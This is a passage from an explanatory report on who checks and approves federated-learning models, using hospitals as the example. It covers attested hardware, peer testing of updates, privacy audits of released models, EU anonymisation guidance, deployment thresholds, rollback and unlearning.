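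An English-language model trained this way used about a third of the privacy budget of the model already in use. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed suggestions stayed about the same in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The improvement comes largely from having all the data available before training starts, which allows better scheduling, so it does not rule out overhead from verification.

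Google had already used similar hardware for product analytics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which a language model summarises people's data inside the hardware, and staff see only combined results with differential privacy applied.

These systems depend on secrets staying protected inside the hardware, and Guo and colleagues point out that attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware. A leak would be particularly serious in Google's design because the phones now upload training data instead of updates. In ExclaveFL's full design, though, the signed records remain reliable even if an attacker reads everything else in the protected area.

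An attested hash is useful to a reviewer only if they can connect it to code that somebody has read. The usual way is to build the program from source and check that the hashes match. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried this for 115 products and open-source projects that use trusted hardware. Of these, 88 did not supply both the source code and something to compare the result with. The researchers could reproduce only ten, three of them with unpublished information from the developers. Only one of the 12 developers they interviewed said reproducibility was a priority.

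The sample covered trusted hardware in general, so the failure rate among federations may differ. Daly and colleagues say that outsiders can rebuild Google's software. A hospital that receives an attestation from a supplier should still ask whether anyone outside the company has rebuilt the supplier's software. Hospitals can share this work, as they can with code reviews.

### Letting participants test each other's updates

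Participants, unlike the coordinator, have real data on which to test an update. Guo and colleagues describe CrowdGuard, in which each participant tests the others' models on its own records inside trusted hardware and votes on whether those models are poisoned. SLVR uses encryption while measuring how much each update changes accuracy on other participants' test data, and combines the results into a score.

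If ten hospitals each tested the other nine hospitals' models, they would run 90 tests per round, or 4,500 over 50 rounds. SLVR reduces this number by assigning only some participants to check each update. Software runs the tests, and people decide whose data to use, how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable and how many votes it takes to exclude a participant.

The result depends heavily on who the testers are. General hospitals might vote against a cancer centre's honest update, and they could also approve an update with a hidden flaw that none of their records trigger. A failed vote is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove misconduct.

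### Synthetic examples for engineers who may not see the data

Engineers often find faults by looking at examples of the data, which they cannot do when the data stays on people's phones. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) tested artificial examples as a substitute, which they generated with models trained under differential privacy.

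Differential privacy expresses its limit with a number called ε (epsilon). If D and D′ are datasets that differ by one person's data, then for any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where M is the training method and δ is a very small allowance. With ε = 1.48, one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 4.4. With ε = 9.22, the factor is about 10,000, which is a weak guarantee.

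In the first experiment, posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum, stood in for phone messages. The researchers introduced a bug that joined the first two words of some sentences, so that the keyboard's model no longer recognised them. An engineer would see more unknown words but not know why. To find the cause, the researchers trained a second model to generate typical unknown words. Without the bug, its most likely outputs were programming terms such as "regex". With the bug in 10% of sentences, seven of the top ten were joined pairs such as "i have", which made the cause obvious. The privacy limit was ε = 9.22.

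The method failed when the bug affected only 1% of sentences. None of the top 20 outputs was a joined pair, and the share of unknown words rose only from 6.52% to 6.63%, so an engineer would have had little reason to look for a fault.

The second experiment simulated a banking app that reads handwriting. A bug swapped light and dark in the images on half the phones. The researchers trained one image generator on users for whom the app worked well and another on users for whom it worked badly, and the two produced clearly different images. But the simulation had only 3,400 users and ε was about 10 million, which gives no real privacy protection. The researchers calculated that a federation of two million users could get similar images with ε between 1.48 and 2.38, but they did not test this.

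Later results for images were mixed. In *GS-WGAN* (2020), a similar bug was easy to see with ε at about 600, still far too high to be a useful guarantee. *Generating Higher-Fidelity Synthetic Datasets with Privacy Guarantees* (2020) used a bug that rotated some of the images. Under standard differential privacy, the generated images were too poor to reveal it, even with ε around 10 million, but it was visible under a different definition of privacy.

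*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) says that debugging and inspection are now common uses of synthetic data in federated learning. It suggests checking the data's quality by training a model on it and sending that model to participants, who test it on their real records. However, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) found that someone with only the synthetic text could often tell whether a particular example had been in the training data, and could sometimes reconstruct a significant part of it. Giving an engineer synthetic data therefore releases information, so somebody should approve the request.

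Synthetic examples are better suited to finding a software bug on many phones than a problem on a single phone. Augenstein and colleagues' privacy limit covers everything a user contributes, so one user's data should not noticeably change the examples. Among hospitals, the limit might instead cover each patient. A mistake in all of one hospital's records could then show up in the examples, but the engineer would still not know which hospital it came from.

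### What people can still judge

| Method | Who can check? | What does a passed check establish? | What can it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size proofs in Armadillo | The server | The update is within the limit | A harmful update within the limit |
| Group sums | The server | The group's total looks normal | Small faults, or faults that cancel out |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues' proofs | Anyone with access to the published proofs | The coordinator applied the exclusion rule correctly | Mistakes in the rule itself |
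| ExclaveFL | Anyone with the signed records | The agreed code ran on unchanged data | Data that was wrong from the start |
| Google's keyboard system | Anyone who reads the log and rebuilds the software | Only the published programs can process the data | Misleading data from a genuine phone |
| Tests by participants | The participants' software | The update works on the testers' data | Faults that only appear in other data |

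When individual updates are hidden, people can still review the protocol, the limits and the code before training begins, while there is time to discuss them, but they cannot tell whether a particular participant behaved well. A participant could run the approved code on false records, send the resulting update and pass every technical check.

A federation of hospitals could prepare for disputes by having each site publish a commitment to its update in every round, as the sites do in Lesaignoux and colleagues' work. If something later looked wrong, an agreed reviewer outside the coordinator's team could ask one hospital to open its commitment, and the hospital could not substitute a different update. Only the reviewer would see the update, and would then have to decide whether the update of −40 was an attack, a mistake or the result of unusual patients.

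## Who checks that a finished model does not reveal its training data?

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but anyone who receives the finished model can examine it. If the model has memorised something about a patient, the recipient may be able to extract it. Before the release, somebody therefore has to judge how much the model reveals.

Staff at trusted research environments have the most experience of such decisions. In these secure facilities, approved researchers analyse sensitive data and staff review every result before it leaves, which is called output checking. Most of these facilities hold their data in one place, so their experience is only indirect evidence about federated learning.

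### Why a model is harder to check than a table

Suppose a researcher wants to export a table showing how many people in each town have a rare disease, and one town has only two patients. A neighbour might recognise them both, so the checker asks the researcher to merge the town with another or remove the figure. Checkers also compare tables. If one table shows 12 people with HIV among 100 patients, and another shows 11 after leaving out one of those patients, the omitted patient has HIV.

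Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that staff sort statistics into safe and unsafe types. Staff check every frequency table, because small counts can identify people. They release regression coefficients with little checking, because each coefficient summarises everyone in the data. A regression with only one or two yes-or-no variables can be equivalent to a frequency table, but a checker can easily spot that.

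A machine-learning model can be less safe to release than a regression, even though it resembles a very large one. Some types of model store copies of training records. A model may also have millions of parameters in a file that people cannot read, which is enough parameters to fit one unusual patient.

For example, a neural network might memorise that a 34-year-old with a rare combination of test results had sepsis. This fact would usually be spread across many parameters and show up only in how the model responds to the patient's record, so a checker would not notice it immediately, as they would a count of 2 in a table.

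It is also unclear what counts as disclosure. An attacker might reconstruct a blurred face that differs from the original photograph but that a friend would recognise, and Ritchie and colleagues found no guidelines on where to draw the line. A model could satisfy computer scientists, who tend to measure how often an attacker would be right, but fail output checkers, who traditionally try to stop anyone from even believing that they have identified somebody.

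### What research environments could and could not find

In *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)*, Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023) report on interviews with 20 research environments, 14 in the UK and six elsewhere. All of them lacked mature procedures and tools for checking models and relied on manual checks, which the researchers thought were probably not fit for purpose.

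The interviews predate most of the tools now available, but manual inspection can still catch many privacy risks. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* (Baragilly, Topham and colleagues, 2026) describes three release requests at PIONEER, a research environment for acute care in Birmingham. Staff found patient data in the files and removed it before release. The paper recreates the cases with synthetic data so that they could be published.

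In one case, a file of performance figures also contained the table used to train the model. In another, a report in web-page format contained whole Excel spreadsheets, encoded as long strings of letters and numbers.

The remaining case involved a support vector machine, a type of model that stores some of its training records to make predictions. The model's file was small, so a checker could not spot the problem from its size. The stored values had been rescaled. For example, if the average age was 60 and the standard deviation was 10, a 75-year-old would appear as 1.5. But the same request included averages that would let a recipient reverse the rescaling. To find the records, a checker had to open a list, a dictionary inside the list, and then the model inside the dictionary.

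These cases show that a skilled person can find records that a file contains in recognisable form. The study covers only files that staff caught, so it cannot show how many others get through. Opening the file would not reveal the memorised sepsis patient, because it contains no stored record of that patient, so the reviewer has to test how the model behaves.

### How a model review works

Guidance and software for such tests now exist. In 2022, the UK project GRAIMATTER published recommendations for releasing models. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, a free software package that checks models before and after training. Findata, the Finnish authority for the secondary use of health data, has a questionnaire for researchers who want to export a model. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall,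 Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) draws on all three to propose a staged review.

Suppose the three hospitals want to release their sepsis model. The review starts with documentation. Findata's form has 28 questions about the model, its training data, its performance, its intended use and the privacy techniques applied. Only one is about whether anyone has tested the model's resistance to attack. The reviewer also needs to know what recipients will get. If recipients get the model's parameters, they can copy the model and test it without limit, and the hospitals can never withdraw it. If recipients can only send queries to a server, the hospitals can limit or stop access, although an attacker can get around a limit by opening many accounts.

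The reviewer then looks for warning signs. GRAIMATTER advises against releasing most models that store training records, and advises that a model file should be far smaller than the training data. SACRO-ML warns researchers about risky settings before training, using limits the research environment has chosen. One such setting is the minimum group size in a decision tree, which sorts patients into groups using a series of questions. The usual default is one patient, much like a table cell with a count of one.

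Another warning sign is a model that is much more accurate on its training records than on new ones. Suppose the sepsis model is right for 95% of its training patients and 80% of other patients. An attacker could guess that every patient the model gets right was in the training data. This would flag 95% of the training patients and 80% of the others, an advantage of 15 percentage points. A large gap therefore shows that the model leaks, but a few patients may be exposed even when the average gap is small.

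If these checks leave any doubt, the reviewer attacks the model. In membership inference, the reviewer tries to tell which records were in the training data, and needs similar records that were not. GRAIMATTER recommends that the environment set some aside and never show them to the researchers. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues suggest 10% of the data. The split should be random. If all the comparison patients came from a later year, the attack might separate the groups by a change in how the hospital recorded blood pressure, which would not show whether the model reveals its training data.

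In LiRA, a leading attack, the reviewer trains reference models on similar data, some with a given patient's record and some without it. Suppose the models trained with the record put the patient's risk of sepsis at about 90%, and the others put it at about 60%. If the hospitals' model puts it at 88%, it was probably trained with the record too. SACRO-ML includes LiRA and a worst-case attack, which is given the list of training records and learns how the model's outputs differ between those records and others. The worst-case attack may overstate the risk from a real attacker, but it leaves some margin for better attacks in future.

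The reviewer then writes a report for whoever decides on the release. Brännvall and colleagues want the report to state the assumed attacker, the criteria set before the test, the smallest leak the test could have found, and the results for the most exposed patients. It should also include earlier failed tests, since a team that retrains and retests often enough may eventually pass by luck. The decision-maker can release the model, refuse, restrict access, or ask for retraining with more protection.

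Practice is uneven. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* (Churches, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform behind several Australian research environments. The platform's developers were still investigating how to check models for these attacks.

### How a test can miss exposed patients

In an example from Brännvall and colleagues, a reviewer tests 1,000 training records with an attack that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. If the model leaks nothing, the attack will still flag one record on average. Three or more flags would occur by chance in 8.0% of such tests, and four or more in 1.9%. By the usual 5% standard, the reviewer needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks.

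If the model does expose some patients and the attack recognises all of them, the number of exposed patients plus the number of false flags has to reach four.

| Exposed patients among the 1,000 | Chance that the test reaches four flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 100% |

If the model exposes two patients, the test will miss the problem about three times out of four. A real attack will also fail to detect some exposed patients. If the attack detects half of them, the model must expose 12 patients before the test has a 95% chance of reaching four flags. If it detects one in ten, the model must expose 67.

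Testing more records lets a reviewer detect exposure affecting a smaller percentage of patients, but not a smaller number. With 100,000 records, the test flags about 100 by chance, and the reviewer needs 118 flags to conclude that the model exposes patients. The model could then expose about 36 patients before the test would reliably show it. Reducing false flags helps more, and if there were none, a single flag would be enough.

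A failed attack therefore shows only that this attack, with the information it had, found no leak large enough to detect. The model may still leak a little, or the attack may be too weak to find a larger leak. In one experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack on a language model identified 18.9% of the training records when its reference model used data from the same source, but only 4.9% when the data came from a similar source. Averages can also hide records that are much more exposed than the rest. In another experiment, an attack identified 4% of records overall but recognised the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

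Brännvall and colleagues argue that reviewers should validate a privacy test before relying on it, as laboratories do with chemical tests. EU rules on drug residues in farm animals, for example, allow a screening test only if it wrongly passes at most 5% of samples that should fail. A reviewer could validate a privacy test by planting made-up records in the training data and checking whether the test finds them. If it doesn't, its failure to find real patients is weak evidence that they are protected. Even a test that finds the planted records may miss the most exposed real patients, whose records may be different.

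Brännvall and colleagues argue convincingly for their proposal, but they did not evaluate any test methods in this paper. They know of no organisation that certifies privacy tests or maintains standard cases for comparing them.

### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet. This protection is especially valuable for a released model, because nobody can recall the copies.

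The privacy parameter ε determines how far the model can change an attacker's beliefs. If the attacker initially gives a probability p that a patient was in the training data, seeing the model can raise it to at most

p · e^ε / (1 − p + p · e^ε)

ignoring the small allowance δ. With ε = 1, a belief of 1% can rise to 2.67%, and a belief of 50% to about 73%. With ε = 8, a belief of 1% could rise to 97%, so the guarantee would be worth little on its own.

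According to guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, values of ε below 1 are generally reasonable, but many systems use values between 1 and 20. Because the added noise reduces accuracy, some critics say that useful models typically need values too high to guarantee much privacy. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a limit.

The people running the project also have to decide what the guarantee covers. If it covers one record and a patient has 20, the limit on that patient's privacy loss is 20 times as high. A hospital that reports ε = 1 per record could be giving very little protection to its most frequent patients, who may well have the most unusual histories.

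Training on more data reduces the risk, but not enough to replace this protection. The University of Helsinki's *How to ensure anonymity of AI systems?* reports on a study which found that models trained on larger datasets are less vulnerable, but that practically eliminating the risk would take datasets too large to be feasible. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) adds that adapting a model already trained on a large dataset exposes the sensitive records less than training from scratch. A federation could therefore reduce the risk by starting from a public model.

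An attack test is useful even with a formal guarantee. The guarantee sets an upper limit on the leak, and a successful attack shows a minimum size for it. If the attack finds a larger leak than the guarantee allows, there is probably a mistake in the software or the calculation. If it finds a much smaller one, the model may be safer than a high ε suggests, though a better attack might find more.

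### A federation needs two assessments

Reviewers in a research environment can concentrate on the results released outside it, but reviewers in a federation also have to consider what its members learn from each other, because every update and every new version of the shared model is a release. Three hospitals that train for 50 rounds send 150 updates. If differential privacy limits the privacy loss in each round to ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a limit of 5 for the whole run, though more careful accounting can give a lower figure.

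In a 2022 pilot, the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, used a regulatory sandbox to advise two healthcare providers that wanted to train a model together. IMY could not rule out that the providers would gain access to each other's personal data, because each could use its own training records to attack the shared model.

IMY said its conclusion did not apply to every form of federated learning. The sandbox consisted of legal guidance and workshops, with no technical tests on personal data, so IMY identified a possible leak but did not measure one. Still, the case shows why a review at the end of training is too late to keep one member's patient data from leaking to the others. By then every member already has the model and may have kept all the earlier versions, so the federation has to assess the exchange before the first round.

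The finished model needs a separate assessment of what it could reveal to the outsiders who will receive it. This is harder in a federation than in a research environment because nobody has all the training records. Each hospital could set aside some of its own records and run the attack locally, and the federation could then pool the counts of flagged records.

The federation should look at each hospital's result as well as the total. Suppose ten hospitals each test 1,000 records with the attack from the earlier example, and the model exposes four patients, all at the cancer centre. Four flags are enough to raise an alarm in the centre's own test, so it is certain to raise one. The pooled test requires 16 flags out of 10,000 records, and has only about a 30% chance of reaching that number. But with ten separate tests, there is a 17% chance that at least one hospital raises a false alarm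 even if the model leaks nothing. The federation would need to agree in advance how to follow up an alarm, for example by repeating the test with records the hospital has not yet used.

### What European authorities expect

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each could realistically find out. This fits the need for two assessments, because a model might be anonymous for a company that knows nothing about the patients but not for a hospital that holds related records.

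Under the guidance, an organisation that processes data on a hospital's behalf has to judge anonymity from the hospital's perspective. A coordinator working on the hospitals' instructions therefore could not treat updates as anonymous merely because it cannot identify the patients itself.

The EDPB sets three criteria: nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something about the person from the data. Data that meets all three counts as anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis. Inference matters most for models. A reviewer can check for it by asking whether a model trained without a patient's records would reveal the same thing about that patient. A higher rate of disease among smokers is a fact about the population, but a model that reveals one smoker's diagnosis only because it was trained on her record has disclosed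 her data.

An organisation can make this assessment for each known recipient, or it can ignore differences between recipients, which is simpler and more cautious. Brännvall and colleagues consider the second approach the natural choice for a published model, since anyone might obtain it.

The draft requires the risk of identification to be insignificant for every individual, a demanding standard for a test that can miss several exposed patients in 1,000. The draft calls for organisations to document their tests but does not explain how to design or validate them, and it does not mention differential privacy.

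The guidelines are not final. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public consultation ran until 30 October. Brännvall and colleagues were still using the consultation version in November. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) says the final version will replace a 2014 opinion once the EDPB adopts it.

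Under the European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, researchers who reuse health data must work in a secure environment. Article 73(2) requires the public body that grants access to review each download request and let only non-personal data leave. The article does not specify how to test a trained model, so these bodies will face the same questions about detection limits as anyone else who checks a model. The regulation is in force, but under its original timetable most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029.

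### Does a person have to sign off every release?

Human review takes longer than the computing. *Five safes task execution service* (Beck, Lockhart-Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes Five Safes TES, software that sends an analysis to several research environments, runs it in each and holds the results for review. Dementias Platform UK, a national research network, uses it. In tests with up to 100,000 synthetic patients, simple tables and summaries took 21 to 51 seconds. Beck and colleagues call this negligible next to the time manual review takes, but they do not report review times.

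Five Safes TES does not support federated learning. Beck and colleagues explain that model parameters can contain information about individuals, and that there is no established general method for confirming that they do not. Repeated updates make the problem worse. At an hour each, the three hospitals' 150 updates would take 150 hours to review, and the checker still could not be sure whether they contained information about individuals.

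One response is to let software do more of the checking. *SACRO* (2023), the report of a UK project on semi-automated checking, describes replacements for common statistical commands that assess the risk while they produce a table, so checkers see the table and the assessment together. For models, the project's software runs attacks and gives staff a report and a recommendation. This makes checks more consistent and leaves experts more time for difficult cases. Software is particularly useful for checking models, because a person cannot test for memorised records without it.

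One reason to require a human decision is that software misses some disclosures. Automatic checks work only on file formats that their developers anticipated, and PIONEER's staff found patient data that ordinary programming tools had not warned them about. Somebody also has to decide whether the release fits the project's permission, how far to trust the recipient and how much risk is acceptable. Baragilly and colleagues recommend that software screen all files and experts inspect the risky ones. Beck and colleagues note that most research environments require human sign-off, and expect wider automation to depend more on changes to those rules than on technology.

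None of these studies measured how often checkers approve a model that leaks, with or without software. It seems reasonable to let software clear routine tables, with occasional spot checks, because mistakes there are usually small and the rules are well established. A person should decide whether to release a model, because release is irreversible and there is no agreed threshold for software to apply. But that person's approval adds little if the test report gives only "no leakage detected" without stating what the test could have detected.

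Who approves a release also matters. In ERICA, a named project controller approves each one, and the project's lead researcher may hold that role despite having an obvious interest in getting the results out. ERICA keeps a copy of every exported file, so data owners can check releases later, but they cannot recall a model that has already been released. Brännvall and colleagues want the people who test a model to be sufficiently independent of those who develop it and those who decide on its release. In a federation, the model owner could ask staff from a hospital outside the development team to choose and run the tests, and the federation could require their agreement before release.

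## Who decides that the model is fit for use, and can that decision be reversed?

A model can perform poorly even if it reveals nothing about its training data. The federation decides whether to approve the shared model, usually based on combined results. Each site then decides whether to use the model on its own patients. A site can be right to refuse a model that the federation was right to approve, because the model may perform well overall but poorly on that site's patients.

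### A good average can hide a bad result

Suppose the three hospitals test their sepsis model on 200 patients who had sepsis, and the federation requires it to detect at least 80% of them.

| Hospital | Patients with sepsis | Shared model detects | Current tool detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20 | 8 (40%) | 13 (65%) |
| Middle | 60 | 51 (85%) | 45 (75%) |
| Largest | 120 | 111 (92.5%) | 96 (80%) |
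| All | 200 | 170 (85%) | 154 (77%) |

The model passes the pooled test comfortably because the largest hospital supplied 60% of the patients. At the smallest hospital, it misses 12 of 20 patients, five more than the tool already in use, but only that hospital's own test set shows this. Twenty patients is a small sample, so the hospital should look at more cases before rejecting the model for good, but it has no reason to switch yet.

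Ellrott and colleagues suggest an audit that calculates performance for each site and patient group, flags sites that contribute rare cases but get poor results, and halts aggregation when the gaps exceed a preset limit. A halt would protect the smallest hospital but hold back a model that helps the other two. Somebody has to decide whether to keep training, adapt the model for one site, or let that site opt out.

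A real federation had a similar problem. Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction*, trained a model on routine blood counts from the hospital Amsterdam UMC and from NHS Blood and Transplant, which had data on English blood donors. Iron deficiency affected 2.8% of Amsterdam's training records and 19.5% of the donors'. The researchers compared models that each site trained alone with three federated methods. The first was the usual average of the sites' models, weighted by site size. FedProx uses the same weights but discourages each site's training from drifting far from the shared model. FedMAP adapts the model to each site and gives more weight to sites whose models fit their data well and stay close to the shared one.

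| Method | AUC, Amsterdam | AUC, donors | Balanced accuracy, Amsterdam | Balanced accuracy, donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 0.947 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.734 |
| Weighted average | 0.938 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.772 |
| FedProx | 0.945 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.777 |
| FedMAP | 0.959 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.788 |

Both sites achieved a higher AUC by training alone than by using the weighted average or FedProx, although the differences are small enough that chance could explain them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of people with the condition whom the model detects and the share of people without it whom the model clears. On that measure, both methods did worse than training alone in Amsterdam but better for the donors. The donor service therefore has to decide which measure matters for its purpose before it can say whether the shared model is an improvement.

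FedMAP did best on most measures, but it complicates approval. When each site runs an adapted version, the federation has no single model to approve, and only the site can test the version it will use.

Zhang and colleagues did not check calibration, that is, whether about 20% of the people given a predicted risk of 20% have the condition. AUC cannot reveal a calibration problem because it depends only on how the model ranks people. If the model doubled everyone's predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who acts on any risk above 10% would treat many more patients. Poor calibration is a realistic worry because the rates of deficiency at the two sites are so different, and Zhang and colleagues say that each site should check calibration before clinical use. They trained the model inside real institutions but do not report a decision to use it in care. Such decisions are rare.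 In a review they cite, only 5.2% of studies of federated learning in healthcare reported any real-life application.

### FL-APU turns the local decision into a threshold

*FL-APU* (Stricker, Peregrina Pérez and colleagues, 2025) describes a software design in which each site sets its own conditions for using a model. The researchers developed it with competing energy companies that want to work together to forecast wind and solar power.

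1. An administrator at the company sets one threshold for deploying a model and another for monitoring it.
2. When training ends, the company's software receives the shared model and can adapt it to local data.
3. A component called the Decision Maker checks whether the adapted model meets the company's requirements. The company tests models on its own private data.
4. If the model passes, the software deploys it without asking anyone.
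5. A monitoring component keeps testing the deployed model. It notifies the administrator when performance reaches the monitoring threshold, and the administrator also hears when a new model fails to qualify.
6. The administrator can then have the company's representative in the federation request another version or a new round of training.

The companies insisted on controlling their own machines and refused to let an outside server start operations on them. Yet the coordinator's administrator can force a site to deploy a particular model. Stricker and colleagues mention this as a way to meet a participant's request, but they do not specify whether a forced model must still pass the site's threshold. A hospital that adopted the design should require forced models to pass it.

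When the threshold is automatic, the administrator decides beforehand what to measure, on which patients, and what score a model must reach, instead of judging each model individually. These choices are easy to get wrong. For example, a rule that requires only a high detection rate would accept a model that raises the alarm for every patient, so the rule also needs a limit on false alarms.

The size of the test set matters too. With 20 sepsis patients and a threshold of 80%, a model has to detect at least 16 to pass. A model that detects 70% of such patients in the long run would still pass about 24% of the time by luck. With 200 sepsis patients, it would pass about 0.1% of the time. The smallest hospital could require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 80%, but then only a model that detected all 20 patients would pass. A person who knows how small the test set is might run a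 longer trial instead. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for organisations in general, describes one option, shadow deployment, where the new model runs alongside the current system without affecting anyone. It allows either a person or an automatic rule to make the decision afterwards.

FL-APU monitors the deployed model by testing it on a fixed set of data. An unchanged model always gives the same answers to the same data, so its score would not change if the hospital bought a new blood analyser or began to admit different patients. To detect such changes, the hospital would have to keep adding data from recent patients with confirmed diagnoses to the test set, which takes staff time. The design also specifies a notification, not an automatic shutdown, so the model may stay in use after an alarm until the administrator acts.

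Stricker and colleagues evaluated FL-APU by listing 40 tasks and checking that some component of the design covers each one. They did not test whether administrators choose sensible thresholds or respond to alarms.

### How Google decides to launch a keyboard model

The best-documented launch decisions are for models that run on phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes the usual sequence. Engineers train several versions of a model, compare them on standard datasets or on devices held out of training, and choose good candidates. Each candidate then goes through manual quality checks, a live comparison with the existing model and a staged rollout, which lets the company reverse a bad release before it reaches too many people. The application's owner sets this process, which is normally the same for models trained in other ways.

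*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the measurements behind more than twenty launches of models for Google's Android keyboard. The live comparisons measured how often people picked a suggested word, how often the suggestion matched the word they finally typed, how often they corrected words, and how fast they typed. With the new German model, people picked suggestions 8.28% more often than with the older, simpler model. In US English, they picked suggestions 0.30% less often than with the previous neural network, although the suggestions were slightly more accurate.

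Google launched the US English model anyway, evidently considering a tiny loss acceptable because the new model had a differential privacy guarantee and the previous one did not. It also required every future neural language model in the keyboard to have one. This approach combines a fixed condition for privacy with a judgement about usefulness, which seems sensible because the live test cannot measure how much privacy is worth. Xu and colleagues thank a coworker for the internal review process, but they do not say who approved each launch or how large a loss would have stopped one. Daly and colleagues, whose 2026 system passed a similar live test, also do not say who decides.

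Google trains and compares these models by language and region, so a bad result in Portuguese is visible even when the English result is good. The result for a whole language could still hide a bad result for a group within it, such as people who write in a dialect, and that group, unlike a hospital, has no test set or administrator of its own.

### Four ways to reverse a decision

People often speak of "rolling back" a model as though it were one action. The table separates four actions that have different effects.

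| Action | What it achieves | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | No further updates enter the model | The current model, which sites may go on using |
| Restore an earlier model | Predictions come from a version that predates the problem | Copies of the bad version, and decisions already based on it |
| Revoke a participant | It cannot join later rounds | Its past influence, and its copy of the model |
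| Remove a past contribution | The new model behaves as if the data had never been there, exactly or roughly | Every earlier version |

Restoring an earlier model is usually the fastest remedy for a harmful release, if someone kept one and knows it is sound. GovTech advises federations to record in advance which versions they can return to. If a fault went unnoticed for six months, the federation may have to choose between the faulty model and one that is six months out of date.

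Privacy protection can limit how far back engineers can restart training. Daly and colleagues describe a program that releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206. The software lets it resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier. If it could repeat round 190, it would add fresh random noise and release a second result from the same data, and anyone comparing the two could learn more than the privacy limit allows. Engineers could still use the model released at round 190, but they could not resume training from it in that run.

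None of the four actions affects a copy that has left the federation's control. If 15 hospitals have the parameters, the federation has to ask each one to delete them, and it cannot check whether they all have. Removing a contribution may also create a new risk, because someone who has both the old model and the cleaned one may learn something about the removed data by comparing them.

### Why deleting an old update is not enough

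Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the same number of patients and train a model with one parameter, which starts at 0. The values that best fit their patients are 36, 4 and 8, respectively. In each round, each hospital's training moves the parameter halfway from the shared value to that hospital's best value, and the coordinator averages the results. Hospital A takes part in round one and then leaves.

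| Round | What happened | What would have happened without A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends 18, B sends 2, C sends 4; average 8 | B sends 2, C sends 4; average 3 |
| 2 | B sends 6, C sends 8; average 7 | B sends 3.5, C sends 5.5; average 4.5 |
| 3 | B sends 5.5, C sends 7.5; average 6.5 | B sends 4.25, C sends 6.25; average 5.25 |

If the coordinator now deletes A's 18 from its archive, the model stays at 6.5. B and C calculated their later updates from a model that A had already influenced, so their numbers also carry some of that influence. Subtracting A's original effect doesn't work either. A raised the first average from 3 to 8, but subtracting that 5 from 6.5 gives 1.5, which is much further from the correct answer of 5.25 than the current model is.

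In this example, A's influence halves with every round. That decline isn't guaranteed in a neural network, because training from a different starting point can produce a quite different result.

### Retraining and its cheaper substitutes

Exact retraining gives the right answer by definition. The coordinator goes back to the last model from before A joined and repeats the later rounds with B and C. If A had joined in round 40 of 50, the federation would need to repeat only 11 rounds. The coordinator would need a saved model from round 39, and B and C would still have to be available with the same data. If B has also left, nobody can reproduce the run.

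Fully retraining a small model is easy. The two-site cancer model with 29 parameters took about half an hour to train, so a federation like that has little excuse for doing anything less. For large models, Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, put the time at days to weeks. They recommend full retraining for small models, and for high-risk models when the number of requests permits it.

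The number of withdrawal requests can be the main obstacle. If one patient withdraws from each of ten hospitals every month, the federation receives 120 requests a year. It could handle them in four batches, but then some patients would wait three months. It could also plan for removal from the start by splitting the data and training a separate model on each part. If the hospitals are grouped into five pairs, only the pair affected by a withdrawal has to retrain. However, each model learns from less data, so accuracy may suffer.

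Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model so that it resembles the one that retraining would have produced. Recent results are promising but modest:

- Goswami (2026), in *PrivEraserVerify*, reports removal up to two to three times faster than retraining on images, handwriting and medical data. A job of 30 days would still take 10 to 15.
- *DynamicFU* presents a method that estimates how much the departing participant contributed and adjusts the strength of the removal accordingly. On data from industrial devices, the result stayed close to full retraining at a much lower computing cost.

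Goswami's method stores important past updates to rebuild the model quickly. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so a federation that uses it cannot store them, and a federation that doesn't use it creates a privacy risk by storing them. Exact retraining avoids both problems because it needs a saved model and a list of who took part, but no old updates.

It is harder to tell whether an approximate method has worked. Porter and colleagues describe a study of models that outline the prostate in scans. After simple fine-tuning meant to remove some of the data, the model still performed well on the removed scans, while full retraining substantially reduced its performance on them. Without the retrained model for comparison, the good performance would have proved little, because a model can do well on scans it has never seen. The most convincing check therefore requires the full retraining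 that the approximate method was meant to avoid.

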